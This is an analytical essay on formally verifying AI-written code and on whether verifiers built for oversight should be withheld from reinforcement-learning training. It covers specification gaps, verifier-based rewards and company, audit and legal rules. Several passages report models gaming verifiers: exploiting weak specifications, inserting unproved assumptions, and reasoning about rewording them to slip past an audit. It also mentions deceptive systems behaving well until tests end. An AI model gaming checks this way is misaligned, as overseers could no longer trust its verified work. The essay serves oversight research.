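Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, explain formal verification with a function that searches a list for a value *x*. In simplified form, with positions counted from 0, the implementation is:

```
i = 0
while i < length(list):
    if list[i] == x:
        return i
    i = i + 1
return i
```

The specification has three clauses:

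1. The answer *i* is at least 0 and at most the length of the list.
2. If *i* is less than the length, the item at position *i* is *x*.
3. No item before position *i* is *x*.

Together they require the function to return the first position of *x*, or the length of the list if *x* isn't there.

The verifier can't try every possible list or determine in advance how many times the loop will run. It needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every pass. Here the invariant is that *i* is between 0 and the list's length and that no item before position *i* is *x*.

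At the start *i* is 0, so there are no earlier items and the invariant holds. On each pass, the function looks at item *i*. If that item is *x*, the function returns, which satisfies clause 2, and the invariant guarantees the other two. If it isn't *x*, the function adds one to *i*, and the invariant still holds because no earlier item is *x*. When the loop runs out of items, *i* equals the length. Clause 2 then requires nothing, and the invariant shows that *x* is nowhere in the list. The loop must end, because the distance between *i* and the length shrinks by one on each pass and can't fall below zero.

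Each of these steps is a proof obligation. The verifier derives the obligations from the code and passes them to an automatic solver, which treats *i* and the list as symbols, so the result holds for lists of any length.

Someone has to supply the invariant, though. Without it, the verifier would reject this function even though the function is correct. A rejection means only that the proof is missing or incomplete, so formal verifiers can raise many false alarms.

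### What the proof leaves out

The specification is still the weak point, as it was for the sorting function. If it omitted clause 3, a function that returned the length without reading the list would pass.

Experts make mistakes like this too. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,006 competitive programming problems with specifications for Verus, a verifier for Rust code. After experts had reviewed the specifications, the team converted most of them into runnable programs, tested them on wrong answers and found 60 that were incomplete. One problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, with −1 standing for "not found". Its specification accepted −9 and −8.

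A gap like that does little harm when nobody is looking for it, since few programmers would return −9 by accident. It matters much more when a saboteur chooses the code, or when training reinforces any code that passes the verifier.

A proof also covers only what the verifier's model of the program includes. If the model ignores time, a function that checks passwords could meet its specification and still leak the password through how long it takes to answer.

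The benchmark SWE-Proof shows a wider gap between a verified model and the actual software. It pairs each of the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified with a separate Python program that models how the repaired software should behave. The verifier, Nagini, checks the model program, while the project's own tests check the repair. Ma and colleagues asked an agent to write both the model program and the repair. In the last evaluation of one training run, the agent produced a verified model program for 89.9% of 109 issues but a working repair for only 63.3%. So for at least 29 issues, the model program was verified but the repair failed its tests.

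### A proof too long to read

A checker can do a great deal when the specification is sound, as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, shows. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. It ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for computer-checkable proofs. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge acknowledged not having mastered much of the surrounding mathematics.

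The Lean community and the maintainers of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026) reprints their joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Mathlib already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several proof checkers accepted the result.

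Two other checks ruled out simple ways to cheat. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof didn't assume what it was supposed to prove. The checkers also ran on an exported copy of the proof, where malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere with them.

Only a small part of Lean, called the kernel, has to be trusted. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. Checking a proof can also be fast. Alpöge and Claude worked on one problem for about six weeks, and two independent checkers accepted the finished proof in about 28 and 3 minutes, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026).

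People only had to agree on one short statement and a few checkers, without having to trust Claude or read its 17 million lines. ENTER.CO quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt as saying that the proof is very likely correct but that no human understands it yet.

Software rarely comes with a specification as convenient as the Riemann hypothesis, a sentence that mathematicians have studied for more than 150 years. A typical SWE-Proof specification is 117 lines long and describes a single repair. Overseers who rely on proofs can stop reading the code, but they have to read the specification much more carefully.

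### The case for guaranteed safety

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), whose authors include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes giving whole AI systems this kind of assurance. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

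Formal verification is appealing for a system that might be cleverer than its overseers, because a proof covers situations that nobody tested, and its validity doesn't depend on the honesty of whoever wrote it. A clean test record shows only that nobody has found a failure yet, and a deceptive system might behave well until the tests are over.

Most objections to the plan concern the world model and the specification. Nobody has an exact model of how people will respond to an AI system's advice, or a formal definition of harm that covers everything people care about. If the model is wrong, the system can cause harm that the proof appeared to rule out. The plan requires quantitative guarantees, which could allow for some uncertainty by putting an upper bound on the probability of harm, but that bound would have to be calculated from the same doubtful model.

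These objections are weaker for code, because the world model is mostly the rules of a programming language, which people have already written down, and many useful specifications are short. Engineers have verified operating-system kernels, compilers and cryptographic software. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* also cites Cedar, Amazon's language for deciding who may access what. The obstacle has been the work of writing proofs. Published proofs are often three to ten times as long as the code, and large projects can take experts years. Formal verification can therefore become routine oversight only if AI writes most of the proofs.

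### How much code models can prove

In *vericoding*, a model receives a formal specification and has to write a program and its proof. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) collected 12,504 specifications for *A Benchmark for Vericoding* and tested off-the-shelf language models on them. On most tasks a model had five attempts and saw the verifier's error messages between them. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus hand routine steps to an automatic solver, while Lean usually needs a more explicit proof. The three sets of tasks also differed, so the success rates don't measure the effect of the language alone.

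Bursuc and colleagues found that the success rate on the easier job of proving existing Dafny programs correct had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. By 2026, strong models could also write most of the programs themselves. Ma and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote verified code for 97.6% of the tasks they held out from DafnyBench, a collection of mostly small programs.

VeriContest is much harder. The table shows how the best model tested, GPT-5.5, did with one attempt at each task.

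| What the model had to write | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Code, from a description in English | 97.5% |
| A specification, from a description in English | 57.2% |
| A proof, given correct code and its specification | 13.8% |
| All three, from a description in English | 6.8% |

The drop from 44% in Verus to 13.8% doesn't mean that models got worse, because VeriContest uses contest problems with longer proofs and these scores allow only one attempt. On a subset of 200 problems, GPT-5.5's success rate on proofs rose to 48.5% when it could revise a failed proof up to ten times using the verifier's messages, compared with 20.5% for ten independent attempts. The tests used models from spring 2026, and the Riemann proof suggests that the best systems have since improved a great deal.

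Still, going by these scores, a company that blocked all unproved code and had GPT-5.5 write each proof in one attempt would block about 86% of correct contest programs. It would then have a strong reason to train a model to write better proofs, and the verifier would be the obvious source of reward for that training.

### Why the checker makes a good reward

Suppose a formal verifier judges the 100 programs in the running example, and a model proves 20 of the 40 correct ones. If the specification is complete, the verifier accepts only those 20. Its acceptance precision is therefore 100%, and the verifier gain is 60 points, compared with 35 for the original verifier. With ten attempts, the system delivers a correct program 89% of the time and never delivers a wrong one. With the original verifier, it delivered a correct program 75% of the time and a wrong one 25% of the time. Rejecting every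 wrong program protects overseers from false acceptances and also keeps wrong programs out of the training signal.

In practice, wrong programs can pass verification when specifications are weak. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* found that in the Dafny training run mentioned in the first section, the model had learned to exploit gaps in the specifications instead of writing the intended programs. After the researcher removed weak tasks and let the model revise its attempts, training raised the success rate from 9.7% to 31.1%, a clear improvement but much smaller than the first run had suggested.

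Another drawback of a pass-or-fail verdict is that the model learns nothing when a whole batch of proofs fails, which happens often because one missing invariant is enough to fail an otherwise correct program.

### Partial credit and a guard against cheating

To address both problems, Ma and colleagues gave a model partial credit for each proof obligation it met and added an audit that could override the verifier.

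Their reward sorts obligations into five kinds: what must be true when a function returns, what must be true when other code calls it, basic safety such as staying inside a list, loop invariants, and termination. Each kind has a weight. When the model writes both code and proof, guarantees about the returned result count most, with a weight of 1. The partial score is

score = sum of (weight × share of obligations proved) / sum of weights

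Suppose a task has four guarantees about the result, with a combined weight of 1, and two safety obligations, with a combined weight of 0.5. An attempt that proves three of the guarantees and both safety obligations scores (1 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) / 1.5, or about 0.83. The researchers counted the obligations before the model started, so it couldn't raise its score by adding easy ones.

A complete proof earns a bonus of 2 points, but first the audit compares the specification in the submitted program with the original, clause by clause. If the model has changed the specification, the attempt loses a point and gets no bonus. The audit also looks for commands that make the verifier accept a statement without proof. An attempt that uses one loses 3 points, which is worse than submitting nothing.

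The audit was needed because 10% to 45% of submissions failed it before training, depending on model size. In one case the specification was impossible to satisfy, so the model inserted an unproved assumption, and the verifier reported that every obligation had been met. After the audit penalised the attempt, the model's written reasoning discussed whether a differently worded assumption would pass the check. By the end of training, the largest model almost never failed the audit. The audit compares specifications exactly, but it searches for forbidden commands using a list, so a trick missing from the list would earn the full reward.

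The researchers also trained a copy of the model solely to write proofs for existing correct code, then froze it. While the main model learned to write programs, the frozen copy tried to complete the proof of each one, and the main model's attempt received the higher of its scores with and without the copy's help.

The table shows how an open model with 35 billion parameters, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, did on 124 DafnyBench tasks kept out of training.

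| Training | Tasks with verified code |
|---|---|
| None | 66.1% |
| Imitating the benchmark's own solutions | 53.2% |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 71.0% |
| Partial credit | 93.5% |

The researchers used the same 124 tasks to pick the best version of each model, which somewhat inflates the trained models' scores. But the pass-or-fail run differed only in its reward, so the gap of more than 22 points is good evidence that partial credit helps. A verifier's explanations improved training far more than its verdicts did. On SWE-Proof's model programs, the same method raised the success rate from 56.3% to 100%.

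Some of this improvement is in writing proofs rather than programs. Ma and colleagues say that most untrained models are much weaker at proofs, and a model that only learned to supply missing invariants would score higher here without writing better code. A company that wants ordinary software needs to know whether the training also improves code when no proof is required.

### From proofs to ordinary repairs

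One experiment comes close to measuring that. For each SWE-Proof issue, the agent had to submit both a verified model program and a repair to the real project. On 109 issues kept out of training, the number of repairs that passed the project's own tests rose from 65 (59.6%) to 79 (72.5%). This is the most direct evidence so far that training with a formal verifier can improve ordinary coding, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the verifier.

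The starting figure of 59.6% is for a model that Ma and colleagues had already trained to write verified programs, not the original Qwen model, so the comparison doesn't show whether that earlier training made the model better or worse at repairs. The later training rewarded repairs directly. The reward included the project's hidden tests, and a repair that passed all of them earned a larger bonus than a complete proof. A model trained on those tests alone might have improved just as much, but the study doesn't include one.

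A second run used the same tests in its reward but had no proof specialist. Its success rate started at 62.4%, peaked at 68.8% and ended at 63.3%, with no clear trend, while the run with the specialist improved fairly steadily. Help with proofs may therefore have contributed to better repairs. But the best results of the two runs differ by only four issues, and there was only one run of each kind. A third run, starting from the same model and rewarded only for passing tests, would give much clearer evidence of what the verifier added.

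### Withholding when the checker is public

A company can keep its own code reviewer out of training, but Dafny, Verus, Nagini and Lean are public software, so anyone can use their output as a reward. A safety team that builds a better checker could keep it private, but the existing ones were good enough to produce the results above. The team can still withhold its specifications, hidden checks and data on how to write proofs.

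Specifications are scarcer than checkers, but training doesn't need many. Ma and colleagues trained on 626 programs from DafnyBench and 391 from SWE-Proof, and Bursuc and colleagues have published thousands of specifications. Training in one language also helps with others. The Dafny-trained model's score on a set of Rust programs rose from 17.2% to 36.6%, although it had never trained on Rust or its verifier. Withholding another thousand specifications of small functions would therefore make little difference. Detailed specifications of large, real software are much rarer, and a company that kept those private might slow others down.

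**Hidden checks** include the wrong answers that Xie and colleagues used to expose gaps and the audit that Ma and colleagues used. Withholding these checks from a training team would make its reward worse, but it would also teach the team's models to exploit weak specifications. A safety team would probably rather share them, just as it would help close loopholes in other training environments.

Proof data seems less valuable than a model already trained to write proofs. Training the model to imitate the benchmark's own solutions made it worse. With help from the proof-writing model, the main model's final score was 4.8 points higher on DafnyBench and 12.5 points higher on SWE-Proof.

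That specialist could also be useful for oversight with very little spillover. In 165 of 1,589 evaluation attempts on DafnyBench, the main model's proof failed and the specialist's version succeeded. The specialist was meant to rewrite the proof without changing the program, so nearly all of those programs must already have met their specifications. If a company ran a specialist like this only on finished code, overseers could approve more correct programs without making the generator better at writing them. Spillover would return if the company used the specialist to choose among the generator's attempts, or put it into the generator's training loop as Ma and colleagues did. The company would also have to keep the specialist's weights separate from the generator's.

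### Secret specifications

A company could give the generator a description in English and show a formal specification only to overseers. A separate model would then try to prove that the finished code met the specification. The generator couldn't tailor its code to gaps in a specification it had never seen, and the training team couldn't use the specification as a reward.

Hiding the specification might not make the generator's code worse. On VeriContest, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code 97.5% of the time from the English description alone, but 84.5% when it also had the formal specification. Models often copied specification-only notation into the program, which then failed to compile.

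Writing the proofs would take the most work. The median VeriContest problem has 33 lines of code, 26 lines of specification and 94 lines of proof. A generator without access to the specification can't write the proof, so the company would need another model that can prove things about unfamiliar code. When a proof attempt fails, someone has to find out whether the code is wrong or the prover wasn't good enough.

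An easier option is to turn the secret specification into tests. Xie and colleagues could do this automatically for 85% of their specifications of correct results. The check would no longer cover every input, but a failed test would reveal an actual wrong answer.

Another way to save work is to specify only what the code must never do. For the "/safedir" function, the specification could require that every file the function opens be inside the permitted folder. A proof of that property would rule out both the honest mistake and the deliberate backdoor, and nobody would have to judge the programmer's intentions. This avoids the difficulty that disguised sabotage causes for other exploit-seeking verifiers, but only for harms that someone has thought to write down. A program that opened the wrong file inside the folder, or never opened any file, would still pass. Passing would therefore be little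 evidence that the function worked, which makes the specification a poor reward on its own.

A specification also becomes harder to keep secret as it is used. If overseers reject a program and explain why, they reveal part of the specification, and the corrected code may later end up in training data. The company would have to keep writing new specifications, or tell developers so little that they struggled to fix the problem.

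Secrecy also means that fewer people can check the specification. Mathematicians could trust the Riemann proof partly because the statement was public and experts had examined it. Xie and colleagues had experts review their specifications and still found 60 with gaps. If the reviewers of a secret specification missed a gap, harmful code could get through with a valid proof attached.

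## The commercial pull to turn verifiers into training signal

A company that keeps a verifier out of training gets less from it than it could. The company has already paid to build the verifier, and using it as a reward may cost little more. It can measure how much this training improves its model, and it knows that competitors can train on verifiers of their own. Some of these points have better evidence than others, but together they make a promise to withhold a verifier hard to keep.

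### Code review as a business

Many customers want code verification because they have more code than they can read, and have no particular interest in AI safety. Anthropic sells Code Review, which assigns a team of AI agents to each pull request. The agents search for bugs in parallel, check their findings to remove false alarms and rank the rest by severity. Only a person can approve the pull request. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the company runs the system on nearly all its own pull requests, and the share that get substantive comments has risen from 16% to 54%. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs customers $15 to $25 on average.

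Anthropic also reports that its engineers' code output tripled in a year. If the number of pull requests tripled too, then for every 84 that used to get no substantive comments, about 138 now get none. Some of those will be good code in which the agents looked for bugs and found none. But growth on that scale gives companies a reason to keep paying for better review. InfoQ's *Anthropic Introduces Agent-Based Code Review for Claude Code* reports doubts about whether busy teams can afford the price or tolerate the wait. It also quotes a user who objected to Claude reviewing code that Claude had written.

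Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, bought the code review company Graphite in December 2025. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said that review was taking up more of programmers' time as writing code got faster (Nolan, 2025, *Cursor acquires code review startup Graphite as AI coding competition heats up*). In 2026 the rocket company SpaceX, which had merged with the AI developer xAI, bought Cursor for $60 billion. SpaceX said the two companies had already spent months training a model together (Fortune, 2026), and Channel Insider's *SpaceX Completes $60 Billion Acquisition of AI Coding Startup Cursor* reports that they collaborated on Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6. Within a year, an independent review business had become part of a company that trains frontier models, though none of this shows that anyone trained a model on Graphite's reviews.

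Cursor also has its own reviewer, Bugbot. Zhao reports in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* that developers resolve nearly 80% of the bugs it identifies before merging the code, up from 52% in July 2025. The next-best product reached 63%, but Cursor ran the comparison itself and used different pull requests for each product, so the ranking is less certain than Bugbot's improvement. Bugbot now learns from developers' downvotes and replies, and from bugs that it missed and human reviewers caught. It turns these into written rules for future reviews, which improves the verifier without changing the generator. Zhao's reason for the change was that offline experiments alone left "a lot of training potential untapped", and the same reasoning applies to a generator.

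### Why a company would train on its verifier

To train a coding agent, a company needs tasks and a way to grade the agent's attempts. Vendors sell the two together as training environments. A typical coding environment contains a software project with a bug, an instruction to fix it and tests that check the repair. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, found that a task usually costs $200 to $2,000. They also cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. Kantrowitz (2026) reports in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that reinforcement learning accounts for more than half of the training work at Scale AI, a large data supplier, up from less than a quarter six months earlier.

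Much of the expense comes from making the grader hard to cheat, which one founder told Barber and Denain takes "many many iterations". A verifier for oversight needs the same work, so these prices suggest that a good one would be expensive, though none of them is for a verifier built for that purpose.

A company can use the same grader to train or test a model, or to pick successful attempts for another model to imitate. An employee of one vendor estimated that customers ask for training environments 10 to 20 times as often as for benchmarks. Barber and Denain also cite an estimate that training on a single task uses about $2,400 of computing power. A bad grader can waste that money, so a company that owns a better one has a strong reason to train with it.

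Reuse isn't always cheap, though. Scoring 64 attempts at one task with a reviewer that costs $20 per review would cost $1,280, raising the cost of training on that task by about half. Anthropic presumably pays less than it charges customers, but a slow, thorough reviewer is still an expensive source of reward. A company might use it only on attempts that pass the tests, or have it label examples for training a cheaper verifier. Trębacz and colleagues recommend different designs for training and customer review, which would also add to the cost of reuse.

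The gain from training is easy to measure. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. In a cycle of about five hours, the company collects billions of tokens of user interactions, converts the reactions into rewards, updates the model and tests the new version. In a live comparison, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The gains are modest, but Cursor can repeat the process several times a day. Any harm to oversight from training on a verifier would be much harder to detect this way.

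The reward in that case came from users, not from a code verifier, though Bugbot's findings could influence it through users who act on them. Jackson and colleagues argue that people trying to get work done are harder to fool than a simulated test. That is true of a broken button but not of a hidden security hole, because users don't react to faults they don't notice. A company that trains on user reactions therefore has a reason to add a verifier to the reward.

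Competitors can often buy the same graders. Halluminate tests AI models on financial work to find their weaknesses, then sells training environments to correct them. In *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026), its chief executive says that four of the top five American developers of closed models are paying customers. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* found at least nine American vendors that sell data to Chinese developers, who reportedly buy some of the same environments as Anthropic and OpenAI. Selling a finished environment to another customer costs the vendor almost nothing. The size of this trade is uncertain. ChinaTalk puts data sales to Chinese developers at about $500 million, but EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) notes that this kind of estimate covers more than training environments.

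A buyer can pay to keep an environment from its rivals, but exclusive deals cost four to five times as much. For 1,000 tasks at $1,000 each, that means $4 million to $5 million instead of $1 million. Even then, as ChinaTalk points out, the vendor can use what it learned to build something similar for another customer.

There is therefore good evidence that graders are expensive, that companies reuse them and that rivals can get them. The evidence is weaker that companies turn verifiers built for oversight into rewards. Google and OpenAI avoid training on the verdicts of their misbehaviour monitors, but mainly to keep those monitors useful. Companies have less reason to avoid training on the verdicts of a reviewer that finds ordinary bugs, because they want their generators to stop writing those bugs. Qwen's researchers have also argued that verifiers and generators need to improve together.

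### The dispute over differential progress

Safety researchers disagree about whether to improve verifiers at all under these conditions. They dispute whether better verification counts as differential progress, meaning that it speeds up safety more than capability.

One side argues that the same weaknesses in models hold back both safety and capability research. A model that can't tell good work from bad without an answer key is both a poor safety researcher and a poor AI developer. Fixing that weakness helps with both, and competitors may be able to copy the fix from even a vague description. Faster AI development also leaves less time for work that is hard to rush, such as passing laws. People usually make this argument about fields like philosophy, where correct answers are hard to establish. It may apply even more strongly to code, where experiments have already measured the gains from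 training on verifiers.

The other side argues that companies will build verifiers anyway, because customers pay for them, and that oversight has to keep up with the models that write code. Trębacz and colleagues make the second argument, that models' ability to check work must grow along with their ability to produce it. If safety teams stopped working on verifiers, generators would still improve, and more unchecked code would go into use.

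Sceptics can reply that if the market will supply verifiers, safety teams should spend their money on something it won't supply. If a safety team can greatly improve verification, it can probably speed up capability too, but if all the easy improvements have already been made, its work will do little for safety.

If commercial teams will build verifiers anyway, a safety team's help does less harm but also less good, so commercial demand is little help in judging which effect is larger. Suppose commercial teams would finish a particular verifier in 12 months, and a safety team's help cuts that to nine. Overseers get the verifier three months early, but so do the people who train generators. If the help saved only one month, both effects would be smaller.

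The best reply to the sceptics is that a safety team can build something different from what the market wants. Customers prefer reviewers that make few comments, and most of them have little reason to pay for a detector of rare sabotage. Such a detector could add oversight the market wouldn't supply and be of little use for training. The sceptics can still point to CriticGPT, which was trained mostly on planted bugs and also got better at finding natural ones. The disagreement is then about whether safety teams can keep a verifier narrow, or keep a broader one out of training.

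Forethought's work-in-progress note *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes restricting the most dangerous capabilities and using grants and prizes to encourage helpful ones, such as forecasting, policy analysis and finding agreements that benefit both sides. This version of differential progress is not specific to verifiers. It describes the ability to do AI research as the most worrying capability. A code verifier is hard to place in this scheme because it helps overseers, but training on it can also improve the coding models that might automate AI research. Someone could therefore support differential progress and still oppose work on general-purpose code verifiers.

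### Rules inside a company

The simplest way to keep a verifier out of training is to separate the teams. The safety team keeps the verifier on its own servers, training programs have no permission to use it, and the system logs every request. This should prevent most accidental use. But the executives responsible for the rule are usually also responsible for the coding product, and they can change the rule if a competitor pulls ahead.

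Separation is harder if the company sells the verifier, because its own training team or a competitor could become a customer. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes a campaign in which the Chinese developer DeepSeek had more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude. In some of them, DeepSeek had Claude grade work against a list of criteria, in effect using Claude as a reward model. Anthropic attributed the campaign to DeepSeek using technical evidence such as IP addresses. A rival that sent fewer requests, or disguised them as ordinary code reviews, would be harder to catch.

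A contract can forbid customers to train on a verifier's output, but the seller still has to detect violations. OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would stop supplying models to Cursor because it wasn't confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms. It proposed a cutoff 11 weeks after the announcement to give developers as much notice as the contract allowed. Although the dispute was about OpenAI's models in general, not code verifiers, it shows that a supplier that doesn't trust a customer may have no better remedy than to stop selling.

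A company could also withhold a verifier for a limited time. Halluminate's chief executive estimates that training environments have to double in complexity every six to eight months to remain useful for frontier models. If the same is true of verifiers, a year's delay would remove much of their training value, because models would by then need tasks about three to four times as complex. A two-week delay would make almost no difference, since the required complexity would rise by only about 5%. The estimate comes from one seller of financial environments, so it is only a rough guide for code.

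Anthropic has adopted a similar delay for a different purpose. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that, as an experiment, the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. This is a partial precedent, because the company gives up something useful to its researchers for a fixed period. But the rule covers new models, not code verifiers, and it doesn't restrict what Anthropic can use as a reward after the two weeks.

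### Outside evaluators, audits and law

An outside evaluator could hold the verifier instead. The developer would submit code, and the evaluator would run the verifier and report serious problems to the developer's safety team or board. The developer's training team couldn't use the verifier directly, and its executives couldn't change that restriction on their own.

This would be difficult for routine code review. The evaluator would have to see confidential code and keep up with a huge volume of it. Information from detailed reports could also reach training data through the code that developers corrected. The arrangement is more practical for occasional checks, such as examining a sample of a new model's code for sabotage before release.

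The evaluator would face commercial pressure too. Halluminate sells training environments aimed at the weaknesses its tests reveal, and reports annualised revenue from them in the mid-eight figures, which is several million dollars per employee. An evaluator with a good private verifier could do the same. To resist, it would probably need steady funding from another source and a binding promise not to sell training products.

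Two developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access similar to employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the evaluators to delay publication. Neither arrangement covers code verifiers or lets the evaluators stop a company from training on one. But because the evaluators already have access to internal systems, they would be well placed to check compliance with a withholding rule if their remit included it.

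To check such a rule, auditors would need records of what went into training. They could compare the verifier's log with the programs that calculate rewards, then trace a random sample of training examples to their sources. If 1% of the examples came from the withheld verifier, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 0.1% did, the chance would fall to 26%. Those figures assume auditors can recognise the examples. They probably could if a file contained the verifier's verdict, but not if it contained only a program that someone had corrected after reading the verdict.

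Auditors could also look for traces of the verifier in trained models. For example, the verifier's owner could make it slightly more likely to accept borderline programs with some harmless quirk, such as an unusual way of naming variables. If a later model's code had the same quirk, that would suggest that someone had trained the model on the verifier's verdicts. The owner would have to make sure that the preference didn't let dangerous code through, and a developer who discovered the quirk could filter it out.

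A law could add penalties that a voluntary audit lacks. Forethought proposes regular capability audits and resident supervisors for companies that do very large training runs, with punishments as severe as prison or losing the right to train models. Only a few companies can afford such runs, so close supervision would be feasible. Forethought compares the rule to laws against financial fraud, which governments enforce even though they can't define every kind of fraud in advance.

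A law on withholding verifiers would be harder to enforce than one on huge training runs, because a huge run needs a great deal of computing power, while adding a verifier to a reward may take only a few lines of code. Lawmakers couldn't ban training on verifiers in general, because every test suite is a verifier, but they could let developers or evaluators register particular verifiers for oversight and make it illegal to train on those. Forethought expects companies to have little reason to break its proposed rules, because they could still make large profits from AI that can't do AI research. But a company whose main product writes code would have a stronger reason to break a rule about code verifiers.

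### What one developer's restraint achieves

If only one developer withholds its verifier from training, the effect on the most capable model available depends on how far ahead that developer is. Suppose its model would score 70 on a coding benchmark if trained with the verifier and 67 without it. If the best rival scores 60, withholding lowers the top score by 3 points. If the rival scores 68, the top score falls by only 2 points, and the developer loses its lead. If the rival already scores 72, withholding has no effect on the top score. Rivals also keep improving, so any delay is temporary unless they hold back too.

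A single developer that keeps its verifier out of training therefore helps its own oversight more than it slows AI development. It keeps an independent check on its models, as it would with any held-out test. It can also train two smaller models, one with the verifier and one without, and publish the difference in capability. That would give lawmakers and other companies a better idea of how much capability developers would give up under a shared rule.

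A company might be more willing to withhold verifiers from training if it knew that its competitors were doing the same. It could promise to withhold certain ones for as long as named rivals did, with an evaluator checking both sides. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in principle confirm that each was keeping its promise without revealing either company's training data to the other. Developers outside the agreement could still train on their own verifiers or buy similar ones from a vendor.
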